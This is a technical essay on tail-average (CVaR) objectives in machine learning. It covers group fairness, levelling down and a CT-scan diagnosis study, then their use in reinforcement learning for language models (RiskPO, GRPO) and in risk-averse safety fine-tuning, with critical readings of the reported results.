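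The first five axioms define a coherent risk measure, because convexity and subadditivity are equivalent when scaling holds. Every mixed CVaR satisfies all seven axioms except the one that puts all its weight on the average loss, which fails aversity. Law invariance requires equal treatment only of groups with equal weight, because exchanging losses between groups of different sizes changes the distribution.

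Williamson and Menon then choose CVaR as their main example. With tail share alpha and weight $p_g$ on group $g$, whose average loss is $L_g(w)$, training solves

$$\min_{w,\,t}\left\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_g p_g\max(L_g(w)-t,\,0)\right\}.$$

*Fairness risk measures* connects the two ends of the range to political philosophy. The maximal group loss matches John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. The average over equally weighted groups matches John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who might turn out to be anyone. The published version cites a 2005 survey by Traub and colleagues in which a position between the two best fitted people's attitudes. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, start from the same thought experiment and also measure fairness by welfare instead of equality.

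The weights $p_g$ are a separate choice. Williamson and Menon's general formula uses the groups' shares of the population, but their formula for a finite dataset weights all groups equally. The difference is large in the example:

| Objective | Weighted by share | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.156 | 0.205 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.300 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

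Weighting groups equally gives small groups more influence, but it makes the result depend on how the designer defines the groups. Splitting A into two identical halves lowers the equally weighted CVaR at 0.5 from 0.300 to 0.264, although nobody's loss has changed. When groups are weighted by share, this split has no effect, and splitting a group into halves with different losses can raise CVaR but never lower it. If each example is its own group, the objective is the average top-k loss of Fan and colleagues.

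### Their experiments

Williamson and Menon trained linear classifiers with a squared hinge loss on a synthetic dataset and on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, with sex as the group attribute. They used 100 random 80/20 train-test splits and tail shares from 0.9 down to 0.1. Their plots show that as the tail shrank, the gap between the two groups' losses fell and the average of the two losses rose.

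The better-off group's loss therefore rose. The worse-off group's loss fell only if the gap shrank by more than twice the rise in the average. The gap and the average make it hard to see whether this happened, and plotting the two groups' losses would have shown it directly.

Five of the nine settings also define the same objective, because with two equally weighted groups, every tail share of 0.5 or less gives the larger of the two losses. On the one split used to compare methods, CVaR achieved trade-offs similar to those of an existing method with explicit fairness constraints. The paper uses alpha for the share left out, except in its formula for the average of the largest group losses, where alpha is the share included.

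### The levelling-down test

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods "level down", making better-off groups worse off without helping anyone else. They imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Flagging more Black patients whose results are uncertain catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. When flagging still more patients is no longer acceptable, a developer could close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients, which would help nobody.

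Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to equality constraints that require groups to have the same rate without specifying what that rate should be. When a method maximises accuracy under such a constraint, the way to equalise the groups with the least loss of accuracy is often to change uncertain predictions in both, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other. They found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360.

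To test whether a tail average does the same, write the objective as the average loss plus a penalty of strength $c$:

$$\text{average}+c\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\text{average})=(1-c)\,\text{average}+c\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

For $c$ between 0 and 1, this is a mix of the mean and CVaR in which no group has a negative weight, so raising a group's loss never lowers the objective. When $c$ is above 1, the mean has a negative weight, and so does every group wholly outside the tail. At $c=2$, the weights on A, B, C and D are −0.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.9.

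| Losses of A, B, C and D | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.228 | 0.300 | 0.444 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.260 | 0.300 | 0.380 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The second row raises the losses of A and B and lowers no group's loss. The even mix scores this change as worse, while the objective at $c=2$ scores it as better. At $c=2$, even the last row, where every group does as badly as D, scores better than the original losses. The levelling-down objection therefore applies to strong penalties but not to mixed CVaRs.

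Williamson and Menon quote a theorem that the average plus a penalty is monotone if and only if, for every possible set of losses, the penalty is at most the largest loss minus the average. This condition always holds when $c\le1$, because CVaR is at most the largest loss. However, they also allow a designer to multiply the penalty by any positive number, and a large enough multiplier violates the condition.

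The same boundary applies to the common practice of penalising the gap between two groups' losses. If the groups have equal weight, the larger loss exceeds the average by half the gap. Adding $b$ times the gap to the average therefore puts weight $2b$ on the maximum and $1-2b$ on the average. This is a mixed CVaR up to $b=0.5$, but above that the objective can improve when the group with the lower loss is made worse off.

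Pure CVaR, at $c=1$, scores the first two rows of the table the same, because it neither rewards nor penalises harm to a group that stays outside the tail. Including the average loss in the objective adds a penalty for such harm. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, call a model Pareto-efficient if no other available model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Any model that minimises a mix including the average has this property, because another model that helped one group and harmed none would have a lower average and no higher CVaR.

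The mix can still make one group worse off to help another. Suppose a change raises A's loss from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers D's from 0.40 to 0.34. The average loss rises from 0.156 to 0.158, but the even mix falls from 0.228 to 0.214. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) uses a stricter rule, under which no group's loss may exceed its loss under ordinary training. That rule would forbid the change if the original model came from average-loss training. The even mix gives the loss of each member of D six times the weight of the loss of each member of A, and a designer who chooses the mix should be willing to defend that ratio.

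### Comparison with equal error rates

A tail average gives priority to badly served groups, but it doesn't require equal losses across groups. Suppose another model gives all four groups a loss of 0.25. Its CVaR at 0.2 is 0.25, which is lower than the original model's 0.30. But the even mix is lower for the original model, at 0.228 compared with 0.25, so choosing by the even mix leaves D with a loss of 0.40.

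Martinez and colleagues prove that no group has a lower loss under an equal-loss model than under the model that minimizes the maximal group loss, so adding an equality requirement to that objective benefits no group. If every group has loss $e$ under the equal-loss model, the smallest achievable maximum is at most $e$, so every group's loss under the minimizing model is also at most $e$. The example shows that this argument does not extend to the even mix.

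Gap measures can also hide losses that rise for every group. If two groups' losses rise by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, a fact that *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses in a proof. A mixed CVaR would rise by that amount.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found such deterioration in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They tested a range of fairness methods on the CelebA photographs, with sex as the group attribute, and averaged the results over 13 classification tasks. The existing methods made the classifiers less accurate for both sexes, and accuracy fell more for the group that had done better. They attribute this to the near-perfect fit of large networks described earlier, which leaves a fairness penalty computed on the training data with little to correct.

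Zietlow and colleagues' method generates synthetic training images for the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data. With 10,000 original images and two groups, it raised the lower group's accuracy from 85.68% to 85.93%, while the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.18 to 25.00 percentage points. The gain is small, but it shows that accuracy for the worst group can improve while the gap between groups widens. They recommend judging a model by its error on the worst group.

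Some fairness criteria concern things that a tail average of losses does not measure:

- Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group. A classifier that makes no errors has a CVaR of zero but violates parity whenever the groups have different rates of positive labels.
- Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group. If one group's errors are all missed cancers and the other's are all false alarms, their error rates can still be equal. Defining groups by both sex and true label would make the difference visible to CVaR.
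- Neither the loss nor its tail shows whether past discrimination has distorted the labels themselves. Martinez and colleagues assume explicitly that the labels are trustworthy.

CVaR can also be used in an equality criterion. Suh and Uryasev, in *Fair Classification with Tail-Distribution Constraints*, apply it to risk scores instead of losses, because an extreme score can have harsher consequences than one just above the cut-off. They trained a model on the COMPAS reoffending data with limits on the CVaR of Black and white defendants' scores. In one version, the highest 47.04% of scores had the same average in both groups. This controls how severe the predictions are, but not whether they are correct.

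### Groups with noisier labels

A group can have a high loss because the model serves it badly or because its outcomes are hard to predict. For cross-entropy, Martinez and colleagues split the loss of group $g$ into two parts:

$$L_g=H(Y\mid X,g)+\mathbb{E}_{X\mid g}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y\mid X,g)\,\|\,h(X)\big)\right].$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$ when the features $X$ and the group are known. No model using those features can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's true label probabilities and the model's predictions $h(X)$, and it is the only part training can change.

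Suppose that D has a loss of 0.40, of which 0.38 is unavoidable, and C has a loss of 0.20, of which only 0.05 is unavoidable. CVaR at a tail share of 0.1 gives all its weight to D, whose loss can fall by at most 0.02, and none to C, whose loss can fall by up to 0.15. The even mix at a tail share of 0.2 gives C a weight of 0.35, so this problem affects it less.

Requiring equal losses is even worse here. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) points out that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their losses only by doing harm. For A, B and C to have equal losses, each group's loss would have to be at least 0.38.

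One remedy is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss before taking the tail, but that loss is unknown, and an estimate from a model trained on one small group is unreliable. Subtraction can also hide an injustice, since a group's outcomes may look unpredictable only because nobody collected the features that would predict them. In that case, collecting those features would help the group more than any reweighting.

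The conflict between groups disappears if the features identify each example's group and the model is flexible enough to use this information. The model can then make the best predictions for every group at once, and any positive group weights lead to the same result, given enough data.

### Overlapping groups

Average losses for single attributes, such as sex or age, can hide high losses for particular combinations of them. Suppose young women and old men have a loss of 0.4, young men and old women have a loss of 0, and the four combinations are equally common. Women, men, the young and the old then all have an average loss of 0.2, so CVaR over those four groups is 0.2 at every tail share. CVaR over the four combinations is 0.4 at a tail share of 0.5.

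Williamson and Menon suggest treating each combination of attributes as a group, with a weight equal to the product of the attributes' weights. If the attributes are correlated, these products can differ greatly from the combinations' real shares and give weight to combinations with almost no data. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a system for diagnosing stroke, applies group DRO to 12 demographic groups, with age, sex and posture as the recorded attributes. Each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations, which makes their average losses harder to estimate.

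A designer can instead keep the overlapping groups and take a weighted CVaR over their average losses. Each person's weight is then the sum of the weights they receive through their groups. Raising anyone's loss still never improves the objective, but only the listed groups are protected.

### An application to CT scans

*Robust Fair Disease Diagnosis in CT Images* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines CVaR over the two sexes with a correction for rare classes. The task is to classify chest scans as normal, COVID-19 or one of two types of lung cancer. Of the 734 training scans, 84 show squamous cell carcinoma, and only five of those are from women.

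The correction, called logit adjustment, adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score during training. This lowers the scores of rare classes most, so the network must learn to score them higher. The adjustment is removed at test time. It does not account for sex, and 94% of the squamous scans come from men. CVaR over the sexes can put extra weight on women, but most of that weight goes to the common diagnoses because the method ignores class. Li and colleagues argue that only the combination of the two methods targets women with the rare cancer.

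The trained model was a three-dimensional ResNet-18, which was tested on 155 scans. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the four classes. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. A100 and L4 are graphics processors.

| Training | Tail share | Men | Women | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, A100 | – | 0.796 | 0.687 | 0.741 | 0.109 |
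| Logit adjustment only, A100 | – | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.799 | 0.122 |
| CVaR only, A100 | 0.7 | 0.874 | 0.759 | 0.817 | 0.115 |
| Both, A100 | 0.8 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.024 |
| Both, L4 | 0.8 | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.009 |
| Both, A100 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.761 | 0.826 | 0.130 |
| Both, L4 | 0.9 | 0.838 | 0.781 | 0.810 | 0.057 |

CVaR alone improved the results for both sexes by over 0.07 but slightly widened the gap between them, so it would count as worse under a criterion based on the gap. The combined method on the L4 had the smallest gap in the table, with women's score the same as with CVaR alone and men's 0.124 lower.

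The best result, on the A100 at a tail share of 0.8, is weak evidence for the method. The same code with the same random seed gave a mean score 0.086 lower on the other processor. Li and colleagues also chose the tail share and the stopping point using the same scans on which they report results. Women's recall for squamous cell carcinoma rose from 0.08 to 0.46, which is consistent with an increase from one to six correct out of 13 scans. This class accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in women's score.

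A more basic doubt comes from the batch size of two scans, since about half of such batches contain only one sex. In the others, each sex's average loss is the loss on a single scan, so CVaR gives more weight to the harder scan, whichever sex it comes from. The training therefore emphasised difficult examples more than it compared men with women. A proper test of CVaR over groups would need larger batches or running averages of each sex's loss.

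Their explanation of the tail share is also reversed. They attribute the wide gap at 0.9 to a tail that is too thin, but in their formula a tail share of 0.9 gives nearly the plain average. With two groups, shares of 0.4 and 0.5 both give the larger of the two groups' losses, so the difference between the mean scores at these settings, 0.738 and 0.761, must come from chance or the implementation.

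Two other 2026 papers address the same task. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) uses group DRO with a penalty that limits how uneven the group weights become. It reports a mean F1 of 0.815, compared with 0.777 for focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. *Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT* (2026) combines focal loss with much more frequent sampling of women with squamous cell carcinoma, so that nearly every batch includes one. The extra sampling targets the neglected patients directly, but it shows the network the same few scans repeatedly. Zietlow and colleagues also recommend collecting more data from the worst-served group, which would address the shortage of scans.

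## Mixed tail objectives in language model training

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming questions by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is one minus the zero-one loss, so a tail average over individual answers ranks models only by accuracy, as shown earlier. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train on a mixed CVaR and score several questions together to try to avoid this problem.

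### Rewards from a checker

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model samples complete answers and a program, such as a unit test or a theorem prover, checks them. Training then makes successful answers more likely. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, each step follows an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

The advantage $A$ is the reward minus some baseline. Adding a constant to every advantage leaves this expectation unchanged.

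*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) a natural default for such training, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) still starts from it. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. If three of ten answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.53 and each wrong one has −0.65. If all ten are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the training step.

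The tail here is the lowest alpha share of rewards, and training maximises its average.

### RiskPO's objective

Ren and colleagues call their objective "Mixed Value-at-Risk". Write $Q_u$ for the reward at quantile level $u$, counted from the lowest. The objective is

$$J=(1+\omega)\int_0^{\alpha}Q_u\,du+\int_{\alpha}^{\beta}Q_u\,du,$$

with $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\omega=0.5$ in the main experiments. Moving one copy of the first integral into the second gives

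$$J=\omega\int_0^{\alpha}Q_u\,du+\int_0^{\beta}Q_u\,du=\omega\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta.$$

The objective is therefore a mixed CVaR, apart from its scale, despite its name. The two coefficients are 0.1 and 0.8, so the mixture weights are 1/9 and 8/9. The lowest fifth of the scores have 1.5 times the weight of the middle three-fifths, and the top fifth have no weight because the mixture leaves out the average of all the scores.

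The advantage follows from the threshold formula, which for rewards is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_t\left\{t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\max(t-R,\,0)\right\}.$$

Substituting this for both components, with optimal thresholds $q_\alpha$ and $q_\beta$, gives

$$J=\omega\alpha q_\alpha+\beta q_\beta-\mathbb{E}\left[\omega\max(q_\alpha-R,0)+\max(q_\beta-R,0)\right].$$

As before, the gradient treats both thresholds as fixed, so the advantage is

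$$A=-\omega\max(q_\alpha-R,\,0)-\max(q_\beta-R,\,0),$$

which equals the longer expression that Ren and colleagues derive. It is never positive, and it is zero for any score at or above the upper threshold.

### Bundles, thresholds and clipping

In the main experiments, RiskPO works as follows.

1. Draw five questions and sample ten answers to each.
2. Shuffle the answers into ten bundles, each with one answer to every question. A bundle's score $R$ is its number of right answers, from 0 to 5.
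3. Change $q_\alpha$ by a small step times $\alpha$ minus the share of bundles that score below it, and update $q_\beta$ in the same way.
4. Compute each bundle's advantage and give it to all five answers in the bundle.
5. Update the model with a limit on how far it can move.

The third step resembles the joint threshold updates described earlier. If half of the model's answers are right, the thresholds settle near 2 and 3, and the advantages are:

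| Right answers in the bundle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step uses the ratio $s$ of an answer's new probability to its old one, raised to the power of one over the answer's length in tokens. It maximises the average of

$$\min\{sA,\ \mathrm{clip}(s,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\},$$

where clip keeps $s$ between the two limits. Because $A$ is never positive, only the lower limit matters. Once $s$ falls below 0.8, the answer stops contributing to the gradient, which prevents repeated updates on the same batch from pushing its probability down much further.

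### Does bundling favour hard questions?

Ren and colleagues argue that bundling strengthens the signal from hard questions and avoids GRPO's zero advantages. A question with ten wrong answers does get nonzero advantages, but these differ only because of the other four questions in each bundle.

For any one question in the bundle, let $S$ be the number of right answers among the other four. Getting the question right changes the bundle's score from $S$ to $S+1$. The questions are drawn independently, so $S$ has the same distribution whether this question is easy or hard. In the example, a right answer raises the advantage by 1.5 when $S$ is 0 or 1, by 1 when $S$ is 2, and by 0 when $S$ is 3 or 4. These cases have probabilities 5/16, 6/16 and 5/16, so the average increase is 0.84 for every question.

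The expected gradient for question $x$ is therefore $0.84\,\nabla p_x$, where $p_x$ is the model's probability of solving it. Training on the average reward gives $\nabla p_x$, so RiskPO only scales the expected gradient by the same factor for every question. If the model can never solve the question, both gradients are zero.

When questions are drawn independently, bundle scores follow a binomial distribution that depends only on the model's average accuracy. Every mixed CVaR of this distribution rises with accuracy, so the objective ranks models by accuracy, as it does for the zero-one loss. This argument leaves out clipping, the adjustment for answer length and random variation between batches, any of which could make RiskPO train differently in practice.

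GRPO gives hard questions more emphasis on average. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies $\nabla p_x$ by $1/\sqrt{p_x(1-p_x)}$, which is 3.3 at a success rate of 10% and 2 at 50%. Very easy questions get the same extra weight as very hard ones.

A designer could target hard questions by estimating each question's success rate from its ten answers and taking CVaR over those rates. But if the model gets no right answers on a fifth of the questions, those questions fill the whole tail at alpha = 0.2 and the gradient is zero. *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds worked examples to the prompt for such questions. Unlike reweighting alone, this can produce some right answers to learn from.

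### Results on small models

Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt. DAPO is a version of GRPO with several engineering changes.

| Benchmark | Problems | GRPO | DAPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
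| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| AMC | 83 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Minerva | 272 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Average | | 40.41 | 43.87 | 46.65 |

RiskPO had the highest score on every benchmark, but the average across benchmarks exaggerates its lead over DAPO. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on its benchmark, and RiskPO solved three more of them than DAPO, one from 2025 and two from 2024. Those three problems account for 1.7 points of its 2.78-point average lead. If every problem counts equally, RiskPO leads by about 1.7 points over 1,590 problems. If the two models' answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.8 points. The error is probably smaller because both models answered the same problems, but this estimate does not include variation between training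 runs.

On other tasks, RiskPO led DAPO by at most one point. It scored 56.2% on MATH against DAPO's 55.2%, tied at 80.3% on the school-level problems of GSM8K, and was 0.6 points ahead in code generation. With a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, the largest model that Ren and colleagues trained, it scored 54.5% on geometry problems against DAPO's 54.3%. No one appears to have independently replicated these results or tested this objective on a larger model yet.

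The ablations use the average score on MATH and GSM8K, where GRPO scored 66.55 and DAPO 67.75.

| Bundle size | Score | Extra tail weight ω | Score | Quantile levels (α, β) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.80 | 0 | 67.20 | 0.1, 0.8 | 66.90 |
| 2 | 67.20 | 0.1 | 67.55 | 0.2, 0.8 | 68.25 |
| 5 | 68.25 | 0.5 | 68.25 | 0.3, 0.8 | 67.50 |
| 8 | 67.00 | 0.6 | 68.10 | 0.4, 0.8 | 67.60 |
| 10 | 66.65 | 1.0 | 67.85 | 0.2, 0.9 | 66.95 |

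The second pair of columns is the most direct test of mixing. At $\omega=0$, the objective is a single CVaR at a tail share of 0.8. This objective scored 1.05 points lower than the mixture and also lower than DAPO.

A difference of this size could be chance, judging from the third pair of columns. Extra weight on the lowest tenth gave 66.90, below the 67.20 for no extra weight, yet extra weight on the lowest fifth gave 68.25. A real effect of the tail share would probably be smoother. The default settings also scored best in all three comparisons, and Ren and colleagues report the same 68.25 as their main result, so that figure may be somewhat optimistic.

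Without bundling, when accuracy is between 20% and 80%, the thresholds are 0 and 1 and the advantage is the reward minus one, which is average-reward training with a constant baseline. Bundling improved on this by 2.45 points, but by the argument above, the gain did not come from an average gradient that favours hard questions.

### The entropy argument

Ren and colleagues also argue that RiskPO prevents entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. Training on average reward can put most of the probability on single outputs, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, and the model then tries fewer alternatives. Ren and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, one step of size $\eta$ changes the entropy for a question by approximately

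$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\log\pi(y\mid x),\,A\right).$$

Entropy falls when the answers that the model already favours also have high advantages. According to a theorem in the RiskPO paper, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is no larger for RiskPO than for average-reward training. The theorem assumes that log-probability is at least average at both reward thresholds, and that it rises from the lower threshold towards the lowest rewards and from the upper threshold towards the highest.

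With right-or-wrong rewards, this assumption can hold for a single question only in a trivial case. The average log-probability over all answers lies between the averages for right and wrong answers. Both can be at least as high as the overall average only if they are equal, which makes both covariances zero. Ren and colleagues tested the assumption by averaging the rewards of 16 answers to each question and comparing log-probabilities across questions. They found the expected pattern, but the theorem concerns different answers to the same question.

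The measured difference in entropy is still large. GRPO's entropy collapsed early in training, while RiskPO's stayed substantially higher. In a separate comparison, entropy fell sharply for a risk-seeking version that emphasised the best bundles, while RiskPO's levelled off at around 0.2. The risk-seeking version led on MATH for the first 50 steps, but then rose only from 52% to 54% while RiskPO rose from 52% to 56%.

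The sign of the advantages could explain RiskPO's higher entropy. A step with only negative advantages moves probability from the sampled answers to answers that the model did not sample. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2025) reports the reverse for a method whose advantages were always positive, and attributes its rapid entropy collapse to the lack of negative advantages. The unbundled version of RiskPO has no positive advantages and no emphasis on the tail, so measuring its entropy would help to separate the effect of the sign from the effect of emphasizing the tail.

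*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) keeps entropy up without a tail objective by adding an entropy-based term directly to the advantage.

### Risk-seeking within each question

Jiang and colleagues train with the opposite sign. For each question they maximise

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma R}\right],$$

where a positive $\gamma$ favours the best answers. In terms of losses this is the tilted loss with a negative tilt. If the model solves the question with probability $p$, the objective equals $\log(1+p(e^\gamma-1))/\gamma$, and its slope in $p$ is largest when $p$ is small. At $\gamma=2$, the slope is 2.28 when one answer in 16 is right and 0.46 when 15 are. An objective that is risk-seeking about the answers to one question is therefore risk-averse across questions, and gives hard ones more weight. A question with only wrong answers still gives no signal, and Jiang and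 colleagues filter such questions out during training.

The experiments covered five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts by about four percentage points on average. Single-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points on three of the models and stayed similar on the other two.

The evaluation used 1,024 answers per problem on most benchmarks, which also makes it a better test of whether training teaches a model anything new. For several models, GRPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model when each had more than 256 attempts per problem. The risk-seeking method beat the untrained model in those cases, but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B.

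Ren and colleagues cite RiskPO's growing lead over GRPO at 8 and 16 attempts as evidence of new reasoning skills. Sixteen attempts are too few to support this claim, because the untrained model might solve the same problems given hundreds.

### Safety fine-tuning

Tail objectives have a clearer purpose when the aim is to avoid rare harmful outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the checker with a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. These rewards take many values, so two models with the same average reward can have very different tails.

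Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* before RiskPO, although Ren and colleagues describe RiskPO as the first use of risk measures in the training objective. Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and toxic comments harmlessly. Training starts with whole batches, because the model first has to see good continuations, and gradually narrows to only the lowest-reward outputs in each batch. The resulting models did better than those trained with ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative or toxic prompts. A mixed objective, which keeps the average reward, would let the model learn from good outputs throughout training.

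*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the tail share as an input, so that users can choose it after training. Each training step draws a random tail share and maximises the CVaR of each prompt's rewards at that share. Without this input, the objective would be a mixed CVaR, and the model would learn one compromise for all tail shares. The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter model; higher scores are better.

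| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, alpha = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Tail share as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On safety, the model trained at 0.1 did almost as well as the adjustable one at both levels, so changing the tail share had little benefit. The safety score measures only harm, so it would not show whether the answers became less useful. The review scores suggest a trade-off, but they varied by about 0.2 to 0.3 between training runs.

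Liu and colleagues also report safety results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All 20 scores for models trained at fixed tail shares are 0.11 or 0.12 higher than the corresponding scores for the 70-million-parameter model. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a constant difference when the scores have standard deviations of about 0.2. Until someone explains this pattern, the table should not count as evidence about larger models.

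Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, weight the harm costs of a model's answers by rank. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the average cost. Their method compares the new model's costs with a reference model's at each quantile and requires the weighted total of the improvements to be large enough. They report that its answers are less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on a separate benchmark, and that its helpfulness is competitive.

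If the new model does at least as well as the reference model at every quantile of cost, it also does at least as well on every mixed CVaR of the costs. But the constraint counts only improvements and ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose the reference model has ten costs of 1, and the new model has nine costs of 0 and one of 20. With equal weights, the measured improvement is 0.9, although the average cost has doubled. A direct limit on a mixed CVaR of the costs would account for the cost of 20.

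### Preference tuning without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies a risk measure at each token to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Its per-token measure differs from a tail average over preference pairs or complete answers. Moghimi and Ku warn that step-by-step risk measures are hard to interpret.

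Taking CVaR over the losses on preference pairs would be simple, but *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that direct preference optimisation already overfits noisy data. Pairs with reversed preference labels would tend to enter the tail first, like the mislabelled examples discussed earlier. Nobody appears to have tested a mixture of CVaR and the average loss on preference pairs.
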